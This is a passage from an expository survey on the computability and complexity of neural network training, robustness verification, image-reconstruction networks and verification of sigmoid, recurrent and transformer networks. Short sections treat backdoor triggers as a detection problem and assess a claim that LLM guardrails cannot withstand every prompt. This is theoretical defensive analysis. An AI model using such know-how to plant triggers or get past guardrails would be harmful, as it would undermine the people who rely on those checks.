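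Finally, the conclusion requires every robust classifier to be an approximate minimiser in a class fixed in advance, and the nearest-neighbour rule shows that this is false. The rule gives each new input the label of the closest training input. Bastounis and colleagues do not apply it to their training sets, and the following argument is not theirs. Suppose that any two training inputs are at least 2s apart. An input closer than s to one of them is then farther than s from all the others, so the rule gives it the label of the nearby training input. If the algorithm receives the training inputs and the new input only to within η, the same reasoning works for all inputs closer than s − 2η to a training input.

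The training sets in the theorem are separated in this way. The six points are at least 2/756 apart whatever δ is, and the true label is constant within 1/756 of each point. Reading every coordinate once with k = 13 is enough for the rule to be correct everywhere within 1/930 of every training point, so the algorithm does not need to determine whether δ is 0. It could also use the same readings to write down a twelve-neuron network like the one described earlier, which ignores x₂. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to a class with twelve hidden neurons only when there are at least 39 training inputs.

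The nearest-neighbour rule offers no guarantee for inputs farther from the training data. On the stripes, for example, the true label changes at x₁ = 1/2, but the rule switches halfway between points 1 and 2, at about 0.533. An input with x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0 therefore gets the wrong label when δ is tiny.

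## How much accuracy is out of reach, and on which inputs

The theorem on approximate minimisers shows that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain size, which is always less than 1/4. It does not rule out rougher answers, which are easy to compute for many problems that no algorithm can solve accurately. In the earlier task of minimising y·x over all x between −1 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1, but an algorithm that prints 0 without reading y is never off by more than 1.

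Hansen's group calls this generalised hardness of approximation. A problem has an approximation threshold ε₀ > 0 if an algorithm can solve it to within any error above ε₀, perhaps quickly, but no algorithm can solve it to within an error below ε₀, however long it runs and however precisely it reads the input.

The name comes from ordinary hardness of approximation, which computer scientists discovered in the 1990s. Consider a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the condition prescribes for it. A fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can always find values that make at least 7/8 of the conditions hold. Johan Håstad proved that no such algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction of the best possible number if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved assumption that some problems whose solutions are quick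 to check are not quick to solve.

In ordinary hardness of approximation, an algorithm with unlimited time could still find the best values by trying every combination. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (Wind, Antun and Hansen, 2023) points out that many of the ordinary thresholds may disappear if P = NP. The generalised thresholds hold whether or not P = NP, and even with unlimited time, because the algorithm lacks information about the input. They also usually concern the distance from a true minimiser, whereas the ordinary ones concern the objective value.

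### Linear programs, basis pursuit and the lasso

Smale's ninth problem is to find a polynomial-time algorithm over the real numbers that decides whether a system of linear inequalities Ax ≥ y has a solution and, if so, computes one. Leonid Khachiyan solved the version with rational data, but the bounds on the running time grow with the number of digits in the input, which is infinite for an irrational number. Bastounis and colleagues therefore restate the problem in the inexact-input model and extend it to related optimisation problems.

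One of their test problems shows how a threshold arises:

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The only minimiser is (1, 0) if δ is slightly positive, and (0, 1/(1 − δ)), which is close to (0, 1), if δ is slightly negative. An algorithm that reads δ to finite precision may have to answer before it can determine the sign. The midpoint (1/2, 1/2) is about 0.71 away from both candidates, and no other point is closer to both, so the threshold is about 0.71. With 0.01 instead of 1 on the right-hand side, the minimisers and the threshold shrink by a factor of 100. An algorithm can then easily guarantee an error of 0.01, but it cannot guarantee an error of 0.001.

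Bastounis and colleagues say that an answer has K correct digits if its error is at most 10^(−K), so they count decimal places, not significant figures. In the shrunken example, the midpoint has two correct digits even though its error is 71% of the solution's length.

Their main theorem covers linear programs and two methods that look for a vector x with few non-zero entries such that Ax is close to the measurements y. Basis pursuit minimises ‖x‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, among all x with ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ η, where η is the noise level. The lasso minimises ‖Ax − y‖₂² + λ‖x‖₁. For each of these problems and every K above 2, there is a class of inputs with three properties:

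- No algorithm can always produce K correct digits.
- Some algorithm always produces K − 1 correct digits, but its running time has no upper bound, even for inputs of a fixed size.
- Some algorithm produces K − 2 correct digits in time polynomial in the number of variables.

An invented example with K = 3 shows how all three can hold at once. Let s(t) be 1 if t is positive and −1 otherwise. The task is to compute 0.03·s(u) + 0.003·s(v) from readings of u and v, where v may be 0 but u never is. Printing 0 gives one correct digit immediately. Two digits require the sign of u. The algorithm eventually finds it because u is not 0, but this can take arbitrarily long because u can be arbitrarily close to 0. Three digits also require deciding whether v is positive, which no algorithm can always do.

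Commercial solvers also fail on the small linear program above. For δ = 2^(−26), the default algorithm in MATLAB's linprog returned an answer 1.4 away from the true minimiser and reported success. 64-bit arithmetic stores 1 − 2^(−26) exactly, and a single comparison with 1 would identify the minimiser, so this failure is not a case of non-computability. The objective values of the two candidates differ by only 0.000000015, so the solver presumably stopped because its answer had a nearly optimal objective value.

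### Networks that reconstruct images

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) leads to optimisation problems of the same kind. The scanner measures m combinations of N unknown pixel values, with m smaller than N, and a reconstruction method must recover the image x from the measurements y = Ax + e, where e is noise. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that the same pattern of K, K − 1 and K − 2 digits holds for neural networks that solve such problems. In these inverse problems the output is a vector and the error is a distance, whereas a classifier outputs a label. The closest counterpart for classifiers is the theorem on approximate minimisers by Bastounis and colleagues, which gives a single failure size rather than a sequence of digits.

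The network must output a minimiser of basis pursuit, the lasso, or the square-root lasso, which uses ‖Ax − y‖₂ without squaring it. For any finite set of measurement vectors, some network outputs an exact minimiser at each of them. This existence theorem guarantees accuracy only at those vectors and doesn't bound how much the output may change nearby, so it doesn't by itself guarantee a stable network.

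The training data contain a fixed number of samples, each in increasingly precise versions. The nth version gives the matrix and the measurements to within 2^(−n), and a vector within 2^(−n) of a minimiser for these approximate values. No version gives a minimiser for the true values. If one did, the algorithm could build a network that reproduces that minimiser.

For every K above 2 and every whole number L, Colbrook and colleagues construct an infinite class of such problems. No algorithm can always produce a network with K correct digits, and a randomised one cannot do so with probability above 1/2. Some algorithm always achieves K − 2 digits from L training data. An algorithm can also achieve K − 1 digits, but no fixed number M of training data is enough. For any M, any randomised algorithm will, on some training set, fail or need more than M data with probability arbitrarily close to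 (N − m)/(N − m + 1), where N is the number of unknowns and m the number of measurements. This is 99% if there are 99 more unknowns than measurements. The number of samples is fixed, so "arbitrarily many training data" means arbitrarily precise versions of the same samples, rather than scans of more patients.

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. They trained a network whose layers imitate the steps of a lasso solver on classes built for K = 1, 3 and 6. Its errors were 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, each too large for K correct digits but small enough for K − 1. Increasing the precision of the data from 2^(−10) to 2^(−30) barely changed the errors. The errors are proportional to 10^(−K), which suggests that the three classes are scaled copies of one construction, like the linear program with 0.01 in place of 1.

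### FIRENETs and the images they can recover

Stability and accuracy conflict in these problems because, with fewer measurements than unknowns, some very different images have almost the same measurements. Suppose a method recovers two images x and x′ to within ε from their exact measurements Ax and Ax′, which differ by less than ε. A perturbation smaller than ε then turns Ax into Ax′ and changes the reconstruction by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2ε. If x contains a tumour and x′ does not, this perturbation can make the method miss the tumour.

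Adversarial training does not resolve the conflict between stability and accuracy. If two training images have identical measurements, the form of adversarial training that Colbrook and colleagues analyse leads the network to output their average, which differs from each image by half the distance between them. A method can be both stable and accurate only on a set where different images have clearly different measurements.

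Colbrook and colleagues use images with few significant wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe an image by its details at different scales. Most natural images are approximately sparse in this sense. They also assume that A has a robust null space property, which implies that

‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ C·‖A(x − x′)‖₂

for all sparse coefficient vectors x and x′, with a constant C. Two sparse images that differ noticeably then also have noticeably different measurements.

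Under these assumptions, an algorithm can construct stable and accurate networks, which Colbrook and colleagues call FIRENETs ("fast iterative restarted networks"). Their layers carry out the steps of an iterative method for the square-root lasso, with restarts at well-chosen steps. The algorithm computes the weights from approximations of A, the sparsity pattern and the constants of the null space property, so it needs no training images. With a number of layers proportional to n, the reconstruction error is at most a constant times η + e^(−n), where η now bounds the noise plus the distance from the image to the nearest sparse one. Adding layers reduces the second term exponentially but doesn't change the first.

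The assumption about A is realistic for some scanners. For the Fourier-type measurements used in MRI, Colbrook and colleagues design a random sampling pattern that gives A the required property with high probability. The pattern requires as many measurements as there are significant coefficients, multiplied by logarithmic factors.

In their experiments, a search found tiny perturbations that completely deformed the output of AUTOMAP, a trained network for MRI reconstruction. The same search, tuned much more carefully, found none that did this to a FIRENET, whose error was at most of the same order as the perturbation. The theorem is better evidence of FIRENETs' stability than this test because it covers perturbations that no search has tried. A third kind of network, trained on noisy pictures of ellipses, was also stable, but it washed out a line of small text that was not in its training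 data. FIRENETs have a similar limit, since the theorem guarantees little accuracy for images that are far from sparse.

### Computing with non-computable functions

Bastounis and colleagues claim that scientists successfully compute with non-computable functions, and they can explain why for basis pursuit. If the matrix A has a robust null space property with constants ρ and τ, and the measurements come from a sparse vector, then the approximation threshold lies between η/2 and 16τη/(1 − ρ), where η is the noise level allowed in the optimisation problem. An algorithm can find a minimiser in polynomial time when the allowed error is above the upper bound, but no algorithm can always find one when the allowed error is below η/2.

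The minimiser is only a means of recovering the unknown vector, and the usual guarantees for basis pursuit allow the two to differ by an amount proportional to η. The user therefore loses very little if the minimiser cannot be computed more accurately than that. However, the theorem does not locate the threshold very precisely. It requires τ > 10 and ρ > 1/3, so the upper bound is more than 240η, over 480 times the lower bound. If η is 0 and the sparse vector fits the measurements exactly, the threshold disappears and an algorithm can compute the minimiser to any number of digits in polynomial time.

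The proof of Kepler's conjecture succeeded for a different reason. It required confirming that the minimum values of about 50,000 linear programs, truncated to six decimals, did not exceed certain bounds. In general, this question is not even in Σ₁, so an algorithm may never confirm a true "yes". But in the proof, all the minimum values were strictly below their bounds, and an algorithm can confirm a strict inequality in finite time.

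Neither explanation extends automatically to classifiers. The first relies on an unknown vector that the minimiser approximates, and on a property of A that has no obvious equivalent in a network with several layers of adjustable weights.

### A sharp threshold in a small network

Wind and colleagues connect these thresholds to how networks train. They study diagonal linear networks, which compute ψ·x with coefficients ψᵢ = aᵢ^p − bᵢ^p, where p is at least 2 and the aᵢ and bᵢ are non-negative weights. These networks can represent only linear functions, but the powers affect which function training finds. All weights start at the same small value α and then follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

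With fewer training examples than coefficients, infinitely many vectors ψ fit the data. Earlier work had shown that the flow ends at one whose norm ‖ψ‖₁ is close to the smallest possible. This does not imply that ψ is close to a minimiser, just as the two candidates in the linear program have almost equal costs but are far apart. Wind and colleagues prove that ψ does approach a particular minimiser of basis pursuit with η = 0. Its distance from that minimiser is at most

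C₁·‖y‖₂·(α^p/‖y‖₂)^(C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ depend on p and on the matrix A of training inputs.

The constants must depend on the data. If the same constants worked for every matrix, one could calculate how small α has to be for any desired accuracy and thereby solve every basis pursuit problem of this kind. But for every K there is a class of these problems whose approximation threshold is exactly 10^(−K), meaning that an algorithm can achieve any larger error but no smaller one. So no computable rule can determine for all data how small α should be.

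This dependence can be extreme. With p = 2 and a single training example with inputs 1 and 1 − δ and target 1, where δ is small and positive, the minimiser is (1, 0). For small α, solving the equations of the flow gives ψ₂ ≈ α^(2δ)·ψ₁, so reducing ψ₂ to 1% of ψ₁ requires an α of about 10^(−1/δ). That is 10^(−10) for δ = 0.1 and 10^(−100) for δ = 0.01. For δ = 0.003, it is smaller than any positive number that 64-bit floating point can represent. A network trained until it fits the data well may therefore still be far from the solution that the theory associates with it, even in a model with two coefficients.

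### Condition numbers and rare inputs

The inputs on which algorithms fail in these theorems may be too rare to matter. Examining this objection requires a measure of how close an input is to one where an algorithm fails. Numerical analysts use condition numbers, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small errors in the input. Turing and, independently, John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine introduced them for systems of linear equations.

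The condition number is often defined as the inverse of the distance to the nearest ill-posed input, where it is infinite. For finding the sign of x, the ill-posed input is 0 and the condition number is 1/|x|. An algorithm has to read about log₂(1/|x|) binary digits of x. When x = 0.000001, the condition number is one million but the algorithm has to read only about 20 digits, so a problem with a large condition number can still take little computation.

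Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen (2023), in *When can you trust feature selection?*, carry out this kind of analysis for the lasso. Statisticians use the lasso to select features, the measured quantities that help to predict another quantity. The selected features are those with non-zero entries in the minimiser, so the answer is a set and is either right or wrong. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen define a condition number for this task and give an algorithm with the following behaviour:

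- If the condition number is finite, the algorithm stops with a correct set of features. Its cost grows with the cube of the number of features and the square of the logarithm of the condition number.
- If the condition number is infinite, the algorithm runs forever.

The algorithm never gives a wrong answer, but it sometimes fails to stop. On any open set of inputs that contains an ill-posed one, every algorithm sometimes does one or the other. A second algorithm computes an upper bound on the condition number whenever the condition number is finite, but the analysis gives users no way to recognise an infinite one.

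In an example with two features, the target is 1, the features have the values 1 − ε and 1, and λ is 0.1. The correct minimiser is (0, 0.95), so the lasso should select only the second feature. MATLAB's lasso routine did so for ε = 0.001. For ε = 0.0001, it returned (0.45, 0.5001), selecting both features. For ε = 0.000001, it returned (0.945, 0), selecting only the wrong one. Moving each feature by ε/2 makes them equal and the problem ill-posed. If distance is measured by the largest change in any entry, the condition number in this last case is therefore at least two million. But its base-2 logarithm is only about 21, so a careful algorithm would have little difficulty.

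Such near-ties are rare when there are only two features. If both are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an exact tie has probability 0, and a gap below 0.000001 has a probability of about two in a million. Near-ties become more common with more features. Bastounis, Cucker and Hansen ran the lasso routine on random problems with one measurement and up to about 10,000 features. For large numbers of features, the routine was most reliable when the features followed an exponential distribution, less reliable for a normal distribution with a small spread, and least reliable for a uniform one.

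One would expect this order from the gap between the two largest features. For N uniform features between 0 and 1, the gap averages 1/(N + 1), or about 0.0001 for N = 10,000. For exponential features with parameter 1, it averages 1 whatever N is. Bastounis and colleagues report similar experiments in their work on Smale's ninth problem, under the heading "Non-computability is not rare". They state that, as N grows, the success rate of one standard solver for basis pursuit tends to 0 for uniform matrices with a single row, but they leave the proof to later work.

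The heading is too strong, because these experiments show that particular solvers often fail on random data, not that every algorithm does. With 10,000 uniform features and one measurement, reading each feature to 20 binary digits and picking the largest would usually give the right answer. Real data may be harder than random data. For example, two columns of a table may record the same quantity in different units, which makes a near-tie likely.

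A small standard condition number does not guarantee that a problem is computable either. On the hard classes for Smale's ninth problem, the standard condition numbers that Bastounis and colleagues consider are all below 180. And some basis pursuit problems with an infinite condition number can be solved in polynomial time. The condition number for the lasso is useful because it is defined to suit the task of finding the selected features.

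There seems to be no comparable analysis for the training of classifiers. A linear program is usually treated as ill-posed when it has several minimisers, but this definition would not work for training, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights gives different weights with the same cost. A suitable definition would have to be based on the network's outputs instead. In the six-point example, the outputs of approximate minimisers jump only at δ = 0, so 1/δ is a natural candidate for measuring how close the problem is to being ill-posed. Nobody appears to have defined a general version of this measure or estimated its size for data sets such as MNIST or ImageNet. The theorem on approximate minimisers gives no such estimate, because the bad training sets it provides for a given algorithm may together have probability 0.

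## Deciding robustness when the network is known exactly

The non-computability theorems concern algorithms that can read their data only to finite precision, but an algorithm can read the weights of a trained network exactly from its file. An algorithm can then always decide whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input with a given radius, although this may take too long to be practical.

### One linear program for each activation pattern

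A ReLU neuron is active if the number it receives is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern lists which neurons are active. Under a fixed pattern, every active neuron outputs the number it receives and every inactive one outputs 0, so the scores are affine functions of the input. One linear inequality per neuron describes the inputs that produce the pattern. In the maximum norm, the permitted perturbations form a box, which linear inequalities also describe. Finding the smallest lead of one class over another for a given pattern is therefore a linear program.

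This gives a procedure for deciding robustness at x with radius ε, where r is the label of x:

1. Choose an activation pattern and write down the inequalities for the pattern and the box.
2. For every other class s, minimise F_r(z) − F_s(z) over all z that satisfy them.
3. Repeat this for every pattern.

If all the minima are positive, the classifier is robust. If one of them is negative, the minimiser is an input in the box that the classifier mislabels. A minimum of 0 means that two classes tie, and the answer depends on the rule for breaking ties. A linear program whose coefficients are fractions has a solution whose entries are also fractions, so a computer can do all of this without rounding.

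For example, a network might have two inputs and the hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). It scores two classes, and the margin between the scores is 1 − h₁ − 1.5·h₂. At the input (0.5, 0.5), both neurons output 0, so the margin is 1. With a radius of 0.25, each coordinate may lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Active neurons | Difference of the scores | Smallest value in the box | Where |
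| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | everywhere |
| h₁ only | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) |
| h₂ only | 1 − 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Both | 2 − 2.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) |

All four values are positive, so the network is robust. Checking the neurons one at a time would not have shown this, because each can reach 0.5 somewhere in the box. If both did so at once, the difference could be as low as −0.25, but no single input makes both reach 0.5.

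For radius ε, the smallest difference is 1 − 3ε, so the robustness radius is 1/3. At ε = 1/3, the classes tie at one corner of the box. Exact arithmetic detects this tie because the computed minimum is exactly 0.

A network with n neurons has at most 2^n patterns, and often far fewer. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches along a line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With 100 or more inputs, however, all 2^100 patterns can occur, and a computer that solved a billion linear programs per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them. A small box leaves fewer patterns to check, because many neurons cannot switch inside it. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the running time is polynomial in the size of the network if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound.

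### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

Rice's theorem seems to contradict all this, because it implies that robustness is undecidable for classifiers written as arbitrary programs. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. It applies here because robustness is a property of the function.

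The following classifier shows why. It contains the text of some program p and takes as input a fraction z between −1/3 and 1/3. If z = 1/n for a whole number n, the classifier runs p for n steps and returns 1 if p has stopped by then. In all other cases it returns 0. It always gives an answer, and it is robust at 0 with radius 1/3 exactly when p never stops. A method that decided robustness for all such classifiers would therefore solve the halting problem.

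A ReLU network cannot reproduce this classifier. The network has no loops, so it performs the same number of operations on every input, whereas the classifier needs more and more steps as z approaches 0. If p stops, the classifier's label also switches infinitely often near 0, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce because it has only finitely many linear pieces.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains the difference in terms of logic. A formula can describe the entire computation of a ReLU network using only addition, multiplication by fixed fractions, comparisons, and words such as "and" and "or", and its length is proportional to the size of the network. Robustness then becomes a statement about real numbers that begins "for every z in the box", and a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 establishes how hard such statements are to decide.

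### Finding a perturbation and proving that none exists

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which every "no" answer does. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. If P ≠ NP, no NP-complete or coNP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

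Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial perturbation exists for a ReLU classifier is NP-complete. Certifying robustness, which means proving that no such perturbation exists, is coNP-complete. They assume that all inputs have the same fixed number of bits, as digital images do.

Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as a short proof of a "yes" to the first question. It takes one bit per neuron, and a computer can check it by solving a linear program. The perturbation itself might seem a simpler proof, since anyone can run the network on the perturbed input, but if the inputs are real numbers, it might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange point out that a well-known proof from 2017 overlooked this problem. Once the activation pattern is known to be valid, standard facts about linear programs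 imply that a perturbation with reasonably few digits exists.

To see why the problem is as hard as any in NP, recall the lists of conditions on yes-or-no variables, where each condition holds if at least one of three variables has the value prescribed for it. Deciding whether some choice of values makes all m conditions hold is a standard NP-complete problem. Wurm gives a network that encodes it:

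- Each variable has one input, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
- Four neurons per variable measure how far the input is above 1/2 and how far it is below, on scales that run from 0 to 1.
- Two neurons per condition add up the three relevant measurements and cap the sum at 1.
- The output M is the total over all conditions.

If all inputs are 0 or 1, M is the number of conditions that hold. Rounding intermediate inputs to the nearest 0 or 1 never lowers M. Let M be the score of one class and m − 1/2 the constant score of the other. If every input is 1/2, M is 0, so the network assigns the second label. A perturbation of size 1/2 can change this label exactly when some choice of 0s and 1s makes all the conditions hold. For 100 variables and 400 conditions, the network for M has only 1,201 neurons. Rescaling the inputs gives the same result for any other radius, however small.

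Sälzer and Lange show that the general question of whether some permitted input produces an output in a given set remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if the weights and constants may take only three values, one of them 0.

Rounding numbers to a fixed grid of values removes the computability barriers, but verification is still hard. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) find that it remains NP-complete for networks that store and process all numbers in a fixed format. They attribute the much greater difficulty seen in earlier work to more complicated specifications, which can refer to the individual bits of a number, rather than to rounding itself, as that work is commonly read.

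These results concern the hardest networks. Trained networks can be much easier, and working verifiers succeed on many of them. Attacks also do better than the theory might suggest. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Marro and Lombardi compared seven standard attacks with exact calculations of the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The smallest distance found by the seven attacks exceeded the true distance by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. Such an error is usually tolerable in an attack but not in certification, where an overestimate could lead to a classifier being declared robust when it is not.

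### Robust training and backdoors

Training a robust network also involves choosing the weights, so the question becomes whether there are weights such that, for every perturbation, the label stays the same. Questions of the form "is there an A such that for every B …" belong to the class Σ_2^P when A and B are short and a computer can check the final condition in polynomial time. The P distinguishes this class from Σ_2 in the SCI hierarchy. Every problem in Σ_2^P is decidable, since an algorithm can try every possible A and B.

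Marro and Lombardi prove that ensuring robustness at training time is Σ_2^P-complete, even for a single input. The algorithm receives the input, the radius, a network with adjustable parameters, and a fast test for which parameters are allowed. The parameters must be restricted because otherwise setting all the weights to 0 would make the network robust.

If Σ_2^P is strictly larger than NP, as most computer scientists believe, robust training is harder than attacking in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason why researchers have broken so many defences, such as defensive distillation and several methods for detecting adversarial inputs. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the theorem relies on networks designed for the proof and the broken defences were mostly heuristics that offered no guarantee. Marro and Lombardi also mention simpler reasons, namely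 that an attacker can study the finished defence and needs only one input where it fails.

A defender can reverse the asymmetry by checking robustness when an input arrives instead of during training. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack with radius ε on every input. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε away and has a different label. Then x is also within ε of x′, so the checker finds a differently labelled input near x′ and flags x′. To avoid being flagged, the attacker has to go farther than ε and find an input with the wrong label such that every point within ε of it has the same label. Marro and Lombardi show that this problem is Σ_2^P-hard. However, the defence requires a lot of computation, because the checker has to solve a coNP-complete problem for each input. It also flags every legitimate input within ε of a decision boundary.

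Wurm places other security properties in the same classes. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a network, often through its training data. Typically, any image with a certain small patch of pixels, called the trigger, receives a label the attacker chose. Detecting a backdoor requires deciding whether there is a trigger that gives every image carrying it this label.

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complete for |
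| --- | --- | --- |
| Does an adversarial perturbation exist? | there is an input | NP |
| Is the classifier robust at x? | for every input | coNP |
| Is the output independent of the secret part of the input? | for every pair of inputs | coNP |
| Can permitted weights make the network robust at x? | there are weights, for every input | Σ_2^P |
| Does some trigger force a chosen label? | there is a trigger, for every input | Σ_2^P |

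Backdoor detection is one level above certifying robustness. No method can detect every backdoor with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker, unless several complexity classes that computer scientists believe to be different are equal. Scanners can still be useful, because they only have to find the triggers that attackers actually plant. However, Wurm's definition covers only triggers that work on every permitted image, and a trigger that works on 99% of them would also be dangerous.

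The result for backdoors assumes that each pixel of the trigger comes from a finite list, such as the 256 grey levels. If pixels can take any real value, the problem is still in Σ_2^P, but nobody knows whether it is complete for that class. In the network that counts conditions, an input of exactly 1/2 is neither "yes" nor "no", so a real-valued trigger can prevent conditions from holding when no trigger made of 0s and 1s could. Wurm suggests that this may be why scanners that search over real numbers sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026. Wurm drafted some of the arguments with the help of a language model and writes that he checked every proof himself.

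### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

The method of activation patterns works only for activation functions made of straight pieces. Some networks instead use the sigmoid function σ(x) = e^x/(e^x + 1), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, or the similar function tanh. No one knows yet whether an algorithm can verify all such networks.

Tarski's method for polynomial equations and inequalities does not cover the exponential function. In the 1950s he asked whether an algorithm can decide statements that also include this function, and the question is still open. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, where NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1).

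One direction of the proof is straightforward. The equation y = σ(x) means the same as y·(e^x + 1) = e^x, so a method for statements with exponentials can also verify networks. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues build the logarithm out of the network's own functions. For x between 0 and 1,

ln(x) = σ^(−1)(x) − 2·tanh^(−1)(x) + NLReLU(x).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), so questions about these networks can express multiplication and a version of the exponential function. Earlier work had shown that deciding statements about these two operations is enough to answer Tarski's question.

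The second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For ordinary sigmoid networks, only the first direction holds, so verifying them might be possible even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. The equivalence also concerns general questions about inputs and outputs, of which robustness is a special case. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. With a single hidden layer, it is decidable without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights.

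To decide robustness on a bounded box, an algorithm can approximate the smallest margin to any accuracy by evaluating the network on finer and finer grids. As with the margin at a single input, it may run forever only if there is a tie, meaning that the minimum is exactly 0. Some ties are easy to prove, such as σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1, but no known method is guaranteed to recognise every one. ReLU networks with rational weights avoid this difficulty because the smallest margin is a fraction whose size can be bounded in advance. For sigmoid networks, the remedy is to allow a small tolerance. According to Isac and colleagues, the problem is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. The open question of whether an algorithm can recognise every tie therefore matters little to anyone who can accept a slightly smaller certified radius.

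### Inputs and computations without a fixed length

The problem becomes undecidable again when a network can process inputs of any length or run for any number of steps. A recurrent network applies the same neurons repeatedly to its own outputs. If the number of steps is fixed, one can rewrite it as an ordinary network with one copy of the neurons for each step, so the method of activation patterns still applies. But a recurrent network that may run indefinitely can simulate a Turing machine.

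The network stores a whole string of bits in one number. Each bit 0 becomes the digit 1, each bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits form a fraction in base 4. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To read the first bit of a number x, the network computes 4x − 2 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLU neurons. Here 4x − 2 is about 1.44, which is reduced to 1, so the first bit is 1. To remove this bit, the network computes 4x − 3 = 7/16, which encodes the remaining string 0, 1. Adding a bit reverses this step. Two such numbers can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape on either side of the scanned square. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this idea in the 1990s to show that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide for every recurrent network whether it ever produces a given output.

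The simulation requires exact fractions of unlimited length, because every stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a 16-bit number can hold only eight stored bits. A recurrent network with 100 neurons of 16 bits each has at most 2^1600 states, so an algorithm could in principle follow its run on a fixed input until a state repeats, which would determine everything the network does afterwards. Isac and colleagues mention that recurrent networks with sigmoid functions can also simulate every Turing machine. These networks also need an unlimited number of states.

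Graph networks take as input a set of points with connections between them, such as a molecule or a social network, and repeatedly combine the values of each point's neighbours. Isac and colleagues report that verification is undecidable for some graph networks. The result assumes exact arithmetic and graphs of unlimited size. If the number of points is bounded and the network uses only sums and ReLU functions, the problem is decidable, because an algorithm can treat each of the finitely many graphs as a separate ReLU network.

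A similar result holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló showed in 2019 that an idealised transformer can simulate every Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the fractions it computes with or on the amount of text it writes before answering. Actual language models round their numbers and can read only a limited amount of text at once (the context window), so this argument does not apply to them.

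### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

Some writers nevertheless derive impossibility results for actual language models. Companies that offer chatbots try to block forbidden requests with guardrails, which are rules and filters that examine the user's prompt. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. One of his theorems covers prompts of unlimited length and another covers finite context windows.

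The proofs adapt Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the text x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so for each n the statement is true for all but finitely many texts x. If a checker could verify proofs of such statements, one could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first valid proof for some prompt x, and outputs x. The number n takes up only about log₂(n) bits of this program, and the rest has a fixed length, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, which contradicts the verified statement. The checker can therefore never verify such a statement for large n, even when it is true.

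This argument shows that a checker cannot prove certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed. But a guardrail doesn't need these facts, because it only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. The proof even assumes that a program can list exactly the forbidden prompts up to any given length. A perfect guardrail could use that program to check whether a prompt is on the list and block it if so.

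A rule that blocks every prompt is also finite, and no attack can get past it. Any theorem that guardrails can always be bypassed must therefore require them to let acceptable prompts through, just as robustness is useful only together with accuracy. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes this requirement, but his proofs do not use it.

The argument is weaker still for systems with a bounded input. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and its context window holds a million of them, there are 10^5,000,000 prompts of full length. This number is finite, so a table could in principle contain the right decision for every prompt. Vassilev correctly notes that nobody has the resources to go through them all, but that limit does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

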